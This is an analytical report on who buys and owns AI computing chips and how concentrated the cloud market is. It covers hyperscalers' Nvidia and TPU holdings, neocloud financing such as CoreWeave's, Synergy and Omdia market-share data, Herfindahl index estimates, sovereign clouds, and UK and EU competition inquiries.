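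Governments help mainly by funding computing capacity or by giving researchers time on public machines. In December 2024, Canada promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre. Switzerland gave researchers time on the Alps supercomputer, where they used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips to train Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters released in 2025. The training used 15 trillion tokens, so it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3's. Public computing time can therefore support a large training run without a commercial chip order, but a lab may have to compete with other research projects for it.

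Owning a cluster usually requires borrowing. In China, 54.3% of computing projects involve finance leases, according to 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026). In a finance lease, a leasing company typically buys the hardware, and the user pays for it in instalments over most of its useful life.

Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks for its 13,800 GB300s. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, describes the loan as limited-recourse, which means the lenders have only a restricted claim on Mistral's other assets if the project can't repay them. The loan comes to about $60,000 per chip, which also covers installation, operation and maintenance. Renting a GB200 on a long contract in 2025 cost about $29,000 a year, so the loan equals roughly two years' rent. Owning can pay off if Mistral keeps the chips busy for much longer than two years.

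Mistral's cluster will train customers' models as well as its own, and run inference, according to Linklaters. Microsoft has since agreed to use part of Mistral's European capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). So Mistral's chip orders are no longer a measure of its own needs.

Mistral is also using customers' advance commitments to support its expansion. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chip-equipment maker ASML and four other large organisations have bought multi-year units of computing capacity. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Mistral raised €3 billion in its September 2026 funding round, less than a tenth of that cost, so most of the money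 will have to come from customers, lenders or new investors.

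## How much cloud providers buy, and for whom

Most AI labs rent their chips, so cloud providers place most of the orders for them. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the five had roughly 14 million.

Google had the most, with the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, or a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to its TPUs. Meta had 2.3 million, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together had about 7 million. Counting only Nvidia chips would put Microsoft first and Google behind Meta.

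These figures include chips that are not yet running, and they count rented chips as the cloud company's. They also count a data centre that a company owns jointly with investors as entirely the company's, so Epoch AI advises against using the figures to value a company's assets.

### How to estimate who owns the chips

Google's and Amazon's own chips were easy to assign until the end of 2025, because neither company seems to have delivered any to outside buyers. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign, because Nvidia rarely says how much a particular customer buys.

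Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's remarks to investors. For much of 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes these to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia put the share at "slightly over 50%", but it now included Meta in the group, so the hyperscalers' share had fallen.

Analysts' estimates help to divide this half among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. The research firm Omdia also estimated that Microsoft bought at least twice as many chips in 2024 as any other hyperscaler. About 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data centres that year, so Microsoft's 19% of the total is a little over 21% of data-centre revenue.

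A company's capital spending provides a check on its estimated share of Nvidia's revenue. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI work, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to 13%. The table applies Epoch AI's estimated shares for 2025 to Nvidia's data-centre revenue of roughly $200 billion.

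| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Implied spending on Nvidia hardware | Capital spending | Nvidia's part of capital spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 21% | $42 billion | $110 billion | 38% |
| Meta | 13% | $26 billion | $72 billion | 36% |
| Oracle | 7–8% | $15 billion | $35 billion | 43% |
| Google | 9% | $18 billion | $90 billion | 20% |
| Amazon | 9% | $18 billion | Over $110 billion | Under 17% |

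The last column is plausible given what these companies spend money on. Google and Amazon also buy chips of their own design, and Amazon builds warehouses. Oracle leases its buildings, so nearly all its capital spending goes to equipment. But this agreement is weak evidence for Meta's and Oracle's shares, because Epoch used capital spending to set them.

Oracle's share can be checked more reliably. It implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. The Abilene data centre that Oracle rents to OpenAI had about 250,000 H100e by September. It is plausible that about half of Oracle's purchases went to its largest project, which serves its largest cloud customer.

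A small correction turns revenue into chips. Hyperscalers pay about 5% to 10% less than neoclouds for the same servers, so their money buys more than the average buyer's:

> Chips per dollar, relative to the average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount. With a share of 50% and a discount of 10%, the result is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so a hyperscaler's share of the chips is about 6% larger than its share of revenue.

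The biggest weakness is the age of the evidence. The analysts' estimates date from early 2025 or before, but Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Most of the chips in the count therefore shipped after the last good evidence on who was buying them. Epoch gives Google and Amazon 9% each because it has little basis for distinguishing between their shares.

The analysts' numbers are also uncertain. Omdia put Meta's 2024 purchases at 224,000 Hopper chips, while Meta had said it planned to buy 340,000. Omdia may have counted only part of the year. The gap matters less for Epoch's estimates, because Epoch uses Omdia's ratios between companies and takes the total from Nvidia's revenue.

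Epoch AI's revisions also indicate how large the error could be. An earlier release put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The later release changed the starting figure to 63%, which new purchases can't explain. Both versions show a rise of seven or eight percentage points, so the upward trend is more certain than the share itself.

### What changed in 2026

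Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales appears to be falling. In the quarter to October 2026, they brought in $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion, up 195% from a year earlier, came from neoclouds, industrial firms and other enterprises.

Those growth rates imply that hyperscale revenue was about $35 billion a year earlier. It grew by about 71%, while its share of the total fell from 69% to 56%.

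Neither percentage is comparable with the older "slightly over 50%", because Nvidia's new hyperscale category probably includes other large internet companies besides the five. A share of 69% in late 2025 is too high for the five alone, given what Nvidia said about them one quarter later. An analyst who treated the 56% as an update of the older figure would wrongly conclude that the share had risen slightly, when it had fallen.

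The assumption that Google owns every TPU also stopped being accurate in 2026. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs through Broadcom, which helps Google design them and supplies the finished chips. Broadcom spoke of one gigawatt of compute for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 TPUv7s, or about 1.4 million H100e.

Google now sells complete TPU systems too. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet didn't explain the increase when it reported its results, but some of it is probably TPU systems awaiting delivery. Counting those systems as Google's own capacity would be a mistake.

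No comparable ownership estimate exists for 2026 yet. The five companies' share may have fallen from 71%, since other buyers' Nvidia purchases grew faster than theirs. More TPUs and Trainium chips would offset part of that drop.

### Whose needs are behind an order

A cloud provider orders chips to meet several kinds of demand. It rents some to AI labs and some to other companies. It uses others to host models, which means running a developer's model and charging customers for the answers. It may also need chips for its own AI lab and for products that run on AI, such as search and advertising. Epoch AI says it can't tell which of these uses is largest across the hyperscalers.

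Google is the only one of the five for which a rough split is possible, because its finance chief said about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. The table combines that statement with the shares Epoch AI assigns to DeepMind.

| Use of Google's working fleet, end of 2025 | Calculation | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips rented to outside customers, and other developers' models | 65% of the cloud half | 1.11 million |
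| Gemini for business customers | 35% of the cloud half | 0.60 million |
| DeepMind's research, and Gemini for consumers | 57% of the internal half | 0.97 million |
| Search, advertising, maps and other products | 43% of the internal half | 0.74 million |

Google provided only the division into halves. Epoch estimates DeepMind's share of the cloud half at 20% to 61%, so outside customers may have had 0.7 to 1.4 million H100e. Search, advertising and the rest may have had 0.3 to 1.0 million.

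Anthropic alone could account for much of the first row. It had about 650,000 H100e of GPUs and TPUs at the end of 2025. Some of the GPUs came from Amazon, but if Google had supplied everything, Anthropic would have used nearly 60% of the chips in that row. A large TPU order may therefore reflect Anthropic's plans more than DeepMind's.

Google's purchases also understate its demand. In July 2026, its finance chief said that supply was limiting the company and that demand was strong from both cloud customers and Google's own businesses. Google planned to rent more capacity from other companies, according to CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026).

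Microsoft's own AI lab is less advanced than DeepMind and presumably uses much less compute. Microsoft rents chips to OpenAI and hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers. It also rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again, so the chips it buys provide only part of the capacity it supplies.

Anthropic is the main user of the chips Amazon designs. Amazon said it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and about half that number were in the Indiana campus built for Anthropic. Amazon's Nvidia chips probably serve a wider range of customers.

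Oracle rents out most of its AI chips, so its orders depend on customers such as OpenAI and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If one of them leaves, Oracle has little internal demand to make up for the loss. Meta, by contrast, had no cloud business in 2025 and split its chips roughly equally between its own lab and the recommender systems behind its advertising.

### Neoclouds

A hyperscaler can buy chips before it knows who will use them, because it has many customers and other profitable businesses. A neocloud usually needs a customer first. It signs a multiyear contract with a large customer, borrows against the promised payments to buy the chips, and repays the lender from the rent. The lender may also have a claim on the chips.

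CoreWeave has to borrow heavily to invest at this scale. It expects revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion in 2026 and capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*. That is nearly three dollars of capital spending for each dollar of revenue, compared with about 40 cents at Alphabet in the third quarter. CoreWeave's net interest expense for that quarter was $846 million, or 23% of its revenue.

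CoreWeave's customers are now financing part of its expansion. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that in one quarter the company spent $7.5 billion more than its operations brought in. Customers paid it $2.1 billion in advance that quarter, and it expects $9 billion in prepayments.

CoreWeave has also ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Unsecured debt gives the lender no claim on particular assets. Without it, CoreWeave's next purchases will depend more on prepayments, share sales and loans secured on specific chips or contracts.

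Global Data Center Hub contrasts this with the four largest hyperscalers, which it says pay for data centres out of operating cash. That contrast has weakened. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares, according to Rijo. But Alphabet made a $26.2 billion profit, while CoreWeave lost $709 million, so Alphabet could cut its capital spending and fund it from operating cash again.

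CoreWeave's two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 45% and 20% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Use of its computing capacity may be even more concentrated, because OpenAI is also a major customer of Microsoft. If Microsoft passed all its CoreWeave capacity on to OpenAI, OpenAI's use would account for 65% of CoreWeave's revenue.

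CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of signed contracts still to fulfil in the autumn of 2026. At its third-quarter rate, it would take in about $88 billion of revenue in six years, roughly the length of its contract with Meta. If its other contracts are about as long, at least $45 billion of the total must be for capacity that wasn't running yet. CoreWeave will need more chips to provide that capacity, so its backlog can help predict its chip orders.

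Much less is known about the other neoclouds. The five hyperscalers own about 60% of Nvidia's AI compute. CoreWeave, SpaceX and official sales to China account for some of the rest, leaving roughly a quarter, or more than 3 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of it.

That is hard to reconcile with an outside estimate, cited by CoreWeave, that the company is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. CoreWeave owned about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025. If both claims are right, around half of the remaining neocloud chips must belong to very small companies or to companies in Asia and elsewhere. Some of the chips in this group may also have been smuggled to China.

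Nvidia attributed about 15% of its 2025 AI sales to government-backed projects, or "sovereign AI", but companies own most of that hardware, and many of those companies are neoclouds outside the United States. Adding sovereign AI to a neocloud total would therefore count many chips twice.

### Companies that change role

Until May 2026, a chip order from SpaceX meant more compute for its Grok models. Anthropic and Google now rent much of SpaceX's capacity, so an analyst can't infer much about the size of the next Grok model from an order for Colossus 2 without also knowing how much of the site is rented out.

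Google is an unusual tenant, since it owns more AI compute than anyone else. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that Google was trying to support some extremely large cloud customers. He said the extra capacity might be very expensive for a few months but would pay off over the life of the deals, CBINEWS reports. Some of the SpaceX chips that Google rents may therefore serve another company.

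Meta had used its own chips, but it began renting from others as well. In 2025 it signed contracts worth $14.2 billion with CoreWeave, $10 billion with Google and $3 billion with Nebius, and reportedly $20 billion with Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these contracts will cost Meta a total of $7 billion to $8 billion a year once all the capacity is running, if the Oracle deal lasts six years. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, $7.5 billion would rent about 640,000 H100e for a year, equal to more than a quarter of what Meta owned at the end of 2025.

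Because of these arrangements, adding up the capacity that cloud companies offer could count the same GPU twice, in both SpaceX's and Google's totals or in both CoreWeave's and Microsoft's. The ownership estimates avoid this double counting.

### Capital spending in 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects their results and forecasts. Microsoft's quarterly figure below is the total minus the other three companies' figures.

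| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

Definitions of capital spending vary. Amazon's quarterly figure includes finance leases, but its forecast covers only cash spending. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* reports a July estimate by the data company FactSet that hyperscalers would spend about $800 billion in 2026, including finance leases and customer prepayments. The totals in the table exclude Oracle, which spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025.

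The forecasts could also prove too high. To reach the bottom of its range, Meta would have to spend at least $49 billion in the last quarter, 41% more than in the third. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, so its demand for chips may not have changed.

Only part of this money buys AI chips. Alphabet says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking, and the rest went to data centres. Its chip purchases for the quarter were therefore at most about $33 billion, and the true figure is lower because the category includes ordinary servers and network equipment. At Amazon, the cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion.

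The 2025 figures suggest that about a third of capital spending went on AI chips and the hardware sold with them. Microsoft and Meta spent 36% to 38% of theirs on Nvidia hardware. Google spent about 34% of its total on Nvidia hardware and TPUs, including $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs. Nvidia's latest quarter fits this pattern, with $60.1 billion in sales to hyperscale customers, equal to 29% of the four companies' spending. That percentage is inflated by sales to Oracle and others, but excludes TPUs, Trainium and AMD's chips. A third of the capital spending forecast for 2026 would be about $240 billion.

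The same sum can buy very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google added about 2.8 million H100e of TPUs and 0.8 million H100e of Nvidia chips in 2025. It paid roughly $4,400 per H100e for the TPUs and $22,500 for the Nvidia hardware. The real gap is smaller, because the Nvidia price includes networking and other parts that Google has to buy separately for its TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 still costs 44% less per hour than a GB200 of similar speed once all costs of ownership are included. Cheaper chips help explain why Google owned the most AI compute in 2025 while ranking third in capital spending.

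## The cloud market outside China

Businesses pay cloud providers for ordinary servers, storage, databases and software tools as well as time on AI chips, and most published market shares cover all of these together. Amazon, Microsoft and Google take more than 60% of this revenue worldwide. Their share held steady until the summer of 2026 and then fell, although some press reports suggest that it rose that year.

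### The three largest providers' share

Most of the market shares quoted in the press come from one firm, Synergy Research Group. Its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three companies at 63% in the third quarter of 2025. Its *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) includes a figure of 67%, which looks like a rise of four points in three quarters.

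The two percentages cover different markets. The 63% is a share of everything Synergy counts: rented servers and storage (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS), ready-made databases and developer tools (platform as a service, or PaaS), and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. The 67% leaves out the private clouds. Synergy's stated definition didn't change between the two reports. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* (2025) already gave 67% for public cloud in the third quarter of 2025.

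| Quarter | Whole market | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Three together | Three together, public cloud only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third, 2025 | $106.9 billion | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% | 67% |
| Fourth, 2025 | $119.1 billion | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% | 68% |
| Second, 2026 | $143.4 billion | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% | 67% |
| Third, 2026 | $168 billion | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% | – |

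The first row adds up to 62% because of rounding. The trade magazine CRN mixed up the two markets in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which gives the three companies 67% of the whole market, although the individual shares it lists add up to 63%. CIO Dive overstated quarterly growth when it reported that spending had risen to $143 billion from $100 billion "in the previous quarter". The $100 billion was for the same quarter a year earlier, and the previous quarter's total was $129 billion, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q1 2026*.

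In the third quarter of 2026, the three companies' combined revenue was about 50% higher than a year earlier, while all other providers' revenue was up about 65% (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the same data, attributes the established providers' weaker position to the rapid growth of neoclouds.

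SpaceX, with 3% of the market, and Anthropic, with 2%, entered Synergy's top ten for the first time and could account for the whole decline in the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Without the two newcomers in the total, that share would have been about 64%.

Including Anthropic in the ranking may also lead to double counting. Anthropic sells access to models that run largely on rented chips, so if Synergy counts both the rent Anthropic pays Amazon and the fees businesses pay Anthropic, it counts revenue from the same machines twice. Anthropic's 2% share comes to about $3.4 billion, only a fifth of its revenue for the quarter, so Synergy must leave out most of Anthropic's sales.

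Dividing a company's reported cloud revenue by Synergy's total can also give the wrong share. Google Cloud's reported $30.7 billion would give it 18% of the market instead of 16%, because that revenue includes Google's office software. Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division had revenue of $39.3 billion in the second quarter, which would give Microsoft 27% instead of 20%, because the division also sells software that customers run on their own servers.

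### Why other analysts' figures differ

The research firm Omdia finds a smaller and more concentrated market than Synergy does. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* reports a total of $110.9 billion, with shares of 32% for Amazon, 22% for Microsoft and 12% for Google, or 66% together. The table above shows the figures for the same quarter from Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*.

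Part of the difference is a matter of definition. Omdia's list of what it counts doesn't include hosted private cloud, so its 66% is closer in kind to Synergy's 68% for public cloud than to the 63%. But the two firms also disagree about how much each company earned:

| Company | Implied revenue, Synergy | Implied revenue, Omdia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $33.3 billion | $35.5 billion |
| Microsoft | $25.0 billion | $24.4 billion |
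| Google | $16.7 billion | $13.3 billion |

Omdia attributes more revenue to Amazon and less to Google than Synergy does, so the two firms probably assign some products differently, in addition to using different totals. An analyst who took Google's 12% share from Omdia and its 15% share from Synergy two quarters later would see a rise of three points, mostly because the source changed.

Gartner (2026) forecasts that customers will spend $42 billion on "AI-optimized" infrastructure services in 2026, about 15% of all IaaS spending. This category must leave out much of what the largest labs pay, because OpenAI alone expects to spend $50 billion on compute that year, and Anthropic spent nearly $19 billion in the first nine months. The forecast is therefore far too low to use as the size of the market for rented AI chips.

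### Concentration, with and without China

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines define a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

Synergy's shares for the third quarter of 2025 give:

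> 29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410

Smaller firms add little to this. None had more than about 4% of the market, and a firm with 4% adds only four points for each percentage point it holds. Their combined 38% share could therefore add at most about 150 points, and probably added about 50.

This worldwide figure combines two markets that are mostly separate. Foreign cloud companies need local partners to operate in mainland China, and American export rules limit the chips that Chinese providers can buy. Alibaba leads the mainland Chinese market with 36%, followed by Huawei with 16% and Tencent with 9%, according to Omdia's *Mainland China’s cloud infrastructure market accelerates to 24% growth in Q3 2025* (2026). Their competition in China does little for a customer in Frankfurt or Chicago, but including their revenue lowers Amazon's share of the worldwide total.

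Omdia put the mainland market at $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 12.5% of Synergy's total for the world. Removing it and rescaling the other shares gives the three American companies about 33%, 23% and 15%:

> 1,410 ÷ 0.875² ≈ 1,840

This calculation is approximate. It subtracts one firm's estimate from another's, assumes that the American companies earn nothing in mainland China, and keeps the Chinese providers' sales abroad in the total. If the right amount to remove were 10%, the index would be about 1,740, so it is not significant that the result is just above 1,800.

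For the third quarter of 2026, the Chinese providers can be removed directly, because Synergy gives Alibaba 4% of the market and six other Chinese companies around 1% each. Without that 10%, the index is about 1,600. In *Mainland China Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rises 26% in Q4 2025*, Omdia expected the Chinese market to grow by 26% in 2026, which would also make it about 10% of the world total.

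| Market | Firms included | Index before smaller firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General cloud, world, third quarter of 2025 | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 1,410 |
| The same without mainland China | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | About 1,840 |
| General cloud, world, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 1,293 |
| The same without Chinese providers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | About 1,600 |
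| General cloud, mainland China, third quarter of 2025 | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent | 1,633 |
| Ownership of AI chips, world, end of 2025 | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | About 1,200 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's ownership estimates and assumes that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle hold similar amounts. The index would be higher if their shares were less equal. Chip ownership looks less concentrated than the general cloud market because Meta and Oracle are large owners, even though the top five owners hold 71% of the world's AI compute.

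No comparable index exists for rented AI chips, because nobody publishes a full set of providers' shares. CoreWeave has about 2% of general cloud revenue, but its share of rented AI compute could be as high as a sixth. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably spend close to $80 billion on compute in 2026, and CoreWeave expects revenue of about $13 billion. The buyers are also unusually concentrated. Two labs account for so much of the spending that they can bargain with their suppliers in a way an ordinary business can't.

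General cloud shares are the right measure for questions about business customers, such as whether a bank could leave its provider or whether a software bundle harms rivals. Data on rented chips, especially unreserved capacity, are needed to work out what a lab pays for compute or whether a new lab could find any. Ownership of AI chips matters most to a government that wants to know how many companies it would have to deal with to monitor or restrict their use.

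### What protects the largest providers

Capital is the most obvious barrier, because neoclouds have to borrow heavily to buy what Amazon can largely pay for from its existing businesses. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to become profitable and that he expects consolidation.

New data centres also need a connection to the electricity grid, which can take years. Local opposition makes existing sites more valuable. In October 2026, a state senator in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, proposed a three-year moratorium on new ones. Such a ban would apply to companies of all sizes, but Amazon and Microsoft would keep their existing sites.

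When chips are scarce, Nvidia and its suppliers decide which buyers have to wait. A hyperscaler can commit to large purchases years ahead, which probably helps it get chips sooner. But Nvidia has a reason to favour smaller clouds, because Google and Amazon compete with it by designing their own chips.

Those in-house chips give their owners a cost advantage that a neocloud can't easily copy, because designing a competitive chip takes years and pays off only at very large volumes. The chips can also make customers less likely to leave, since software written for a TPU needs reworking before it runs well on a GPU. A large lab can handle several kinds of chip at once, as Anthropic does, but a small one may not have the engineers.

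Switching costs affect ordinary businesses and AI labs differently. A business may have years of software built around one provider's databases, staff who know only that provider's tools, and licences that cost more on a rival's cloud. It may also have to pay an egress fee to move its data out.

For a lab, egress fees hardly matter. A training set of 100 trillion tokens takes up about 400 terabytes as plain text. At roughly $50 per terabyte, a typical list price for large transfers, moving it would cost about $20,000, while a training run on that much text could cost more than $100 million. A lab stays with its cloud because of its multiyear contract, the work of adapting its software, and the lack of free capacity elsewhere. Some labs are also tied to their cloud suppliers because those suppliers own shares in them.

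### What weakens their hold

Neoclouds have grown from almost nothing in three years. CoreWeave's revenue was well over $1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about $3.7 billion in the same quarter of 2026. By mid-2026, Synergy counted nine neoclouds among the 40 largest cloud providers. Channel Dive reported that the research firm Forrester expected neoclouds to take in $20 billion in 2026, and that Synergy expected nearly $180 billion by 2030. Revenue would have to grow about 73% a year to get from the first forecast to the second.

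But a neocloud can supply the hyperscalers as well as compete with them. When Microsoft rents capacity from CoreWeave and rents it out again, CoreWeave's growth increases Microsoft's capacity without giving the final customer another provider to choose from. The neoclouds' share of revenue therefore overstates how much independent choice they add.

Oracle's market share rose from 3% to 4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Oracle gives large labs another provider to rent computing from, though much of its growth depends on OpenAI.

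The leading labs have also spread their work across several cloud providers. Each new provider makes it easier for a lab to refuse a bad offer from the others.

The same trend may help the large clouds keep business customers. Omdia notes that Microsoft's Azure added models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral within a few months. A company can now switch from one developer's model to another's without leaving Azure, so it has less reason to change cloud providers.

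### Regional differences and sovereign clouds

AI hardware is even more concentrated by country than by company. IDC (2026), another research firm, found that the United States accounted for $67.9 billion of AI infrastructure spending in the first quarter of 2026, or 76% of the world total. China spent $7.8 billion and Western Europe $5.1 billion. Spending grew fastest in the Middle East and Africa, where it more than tripled to $1.1 billion.

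Synergy lists India, Indonesia, Ireland, Thailand and Malaysia among the major countries where the general cloud market grew fastest in the second quarter of 2026. The American market grew by 49% in a year and the world market by 43%, so the American share increased. Britain and Germany are the largest markets in Europe, but Ireland and the Nordic countries are growing faster.

The cloud markets inside and outside China aren't completely separate. Alibaba opened its fourth data centre in Japan in March 2026, and Tencent plans to expand in Frankfurt. Chinese companies also rent chips from American clouds outside China, so some of the revenue in the market outside China comes from Chinese demand.

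Many governments are uneasy about depending on American providers. The industry has responded with the *sovereign cloud*, a service designed to keep data, and sometimes staff and legal control, within one country or region. American providers now offer several, and SiliconANGLE's *Sovereign or not?* (2026) is a guide for buyers choosing between them. Amazon, for example, opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own German legal entity and staff who live in the European Union.

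Whether such a service is sovereign depends on the threat. Local storage and local staff protect against careless handling of data and against some outages. They protect less against American law, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, even when the company stores it abroad. In June 2025, Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France told the French Senate that he couldn't guarantee French citizens' data would never be handed over to American authorities, though he said this hadn't happened so far.

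A European owner solves that problem but still needs American chips. It also has to find enough customers, and some may be the companies it was meant to replace, as with Microsoft's deal to use part of Mistral's capacity. Mistral's first large cluster has less than 1% of the computing power that Google owned at the end of 2025. An order for a "sovereign" data centre is therefore weak evidence that a country will depend less on the hyperscalers.

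### Competition inquiries

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025 and recommended further investigations of Amazon and Microsoft, according to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*. The CMA estimated that each had 30% to 40% of British spending on infrastructure services. Even at 30% each, the two firms alone give a concentration index of 1,800, so the British market was probably more concentrated than the market outside China as a whole.

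The CMA found that few customers change provider, and it blamed egress fees and technical obstacles. It also found that Microsoft harmed Amazon and Google by charging more for some of its software when customers ran it on those companies' clouds.

Both companies rejected the findings. Amazon called the proposed action unwarranted and pointed to its investment in Britain. Microsoft said the cloud market had never been so dynamic and complained that the recommendations left out Google, one of the fastest-growing providers.

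Market shares since then give Microsoft's argument some support, as Google gained three points in a year and Amazon lost three. But in a market that grows by 55% in a year, new spending alone can shift shares this much, even if no customer leaves its provider. The data are consistent with strong competition for new projects and very little for existing ones.

The CMA's next step was a "strategic market status" investigation, which can lead to binding rules for a company with lasting market power. It covered Microsoft's business software rather than either company's cloud. *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (Adshead, 2026) reports that 25 organisations supported the designation. The Open Cloud Coalition, a trade group that includes Google, put the annual cost to the public sector at £60 million. Its members compete with Microsoft, so the estimate needs an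 independent check.

On October 16, 2026, the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. Its reasons included barriers to switching, and it was also looking at bundling and at how Microsoft treats rivals to its Copilot assistant (Ingham's *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (2026)). The same day, the CMA said that Amazon and Microsoft could do more to make it easier to switch clouds or use several at once (Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026)). *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, argues that only enforceable commitments will work, because large technology companies tend to find ways around regulators' instructions. The page for the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) has listed an outcome since December 2, so the October proposal is no longer the latest step.

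In November 2025, the European Commission opened two inquiries into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, although neither meets the law's usual thresholds for size and number of users. A third inquiry covers whether the act's rules suit cloud services. Amazon warned that designation could hold back innovation and raise costs for European companies, and Microsoft said that the sector was already highly competitive. The Commission aimed to finish the first two inquiries in about 12 months, or around late 2026.

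The Data Act, a separate European law, was adopted in 2023 with a ban on charges for switching providers, effective January 2027. That should help businesses with large archives, but it won't give a lab access to more GPUs.

According to press reports, the US Federal Trade Commission opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 that included its cloud licensing terms. Such investigations are confidential and can end without a public finding. In a January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs, the commission's staff warned that these deals could make it harder for a lab to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud company sensitive information about the lab's technology. The staff didn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

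## Telling firm commitments from conditional ones

Announcements of AI computing deals usually give one large sum, which may be the minimum the buyer has to pay or the most it could pay if both sides keep to the plan for years. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, for example, are worth up to $120.5 billion, but either company can end them in the spring of 2027.

### How binding each kind of deal is

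The table runs from the least to the most binding form.

| Form | What the buyer has promised | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter of intent | Usually only to negotiate | Either side can drop the plan |
| Option | Nothing beyond any fee for the option | The buyer may never use it |
| Cancellable agreement | To pay until the notice period ends | One side gives notice |
| Take-or-pay minimum | To pay a minimum sum, whether or not it uses the capacity | The supplier fails to deliver, or the buyer runs out of money |
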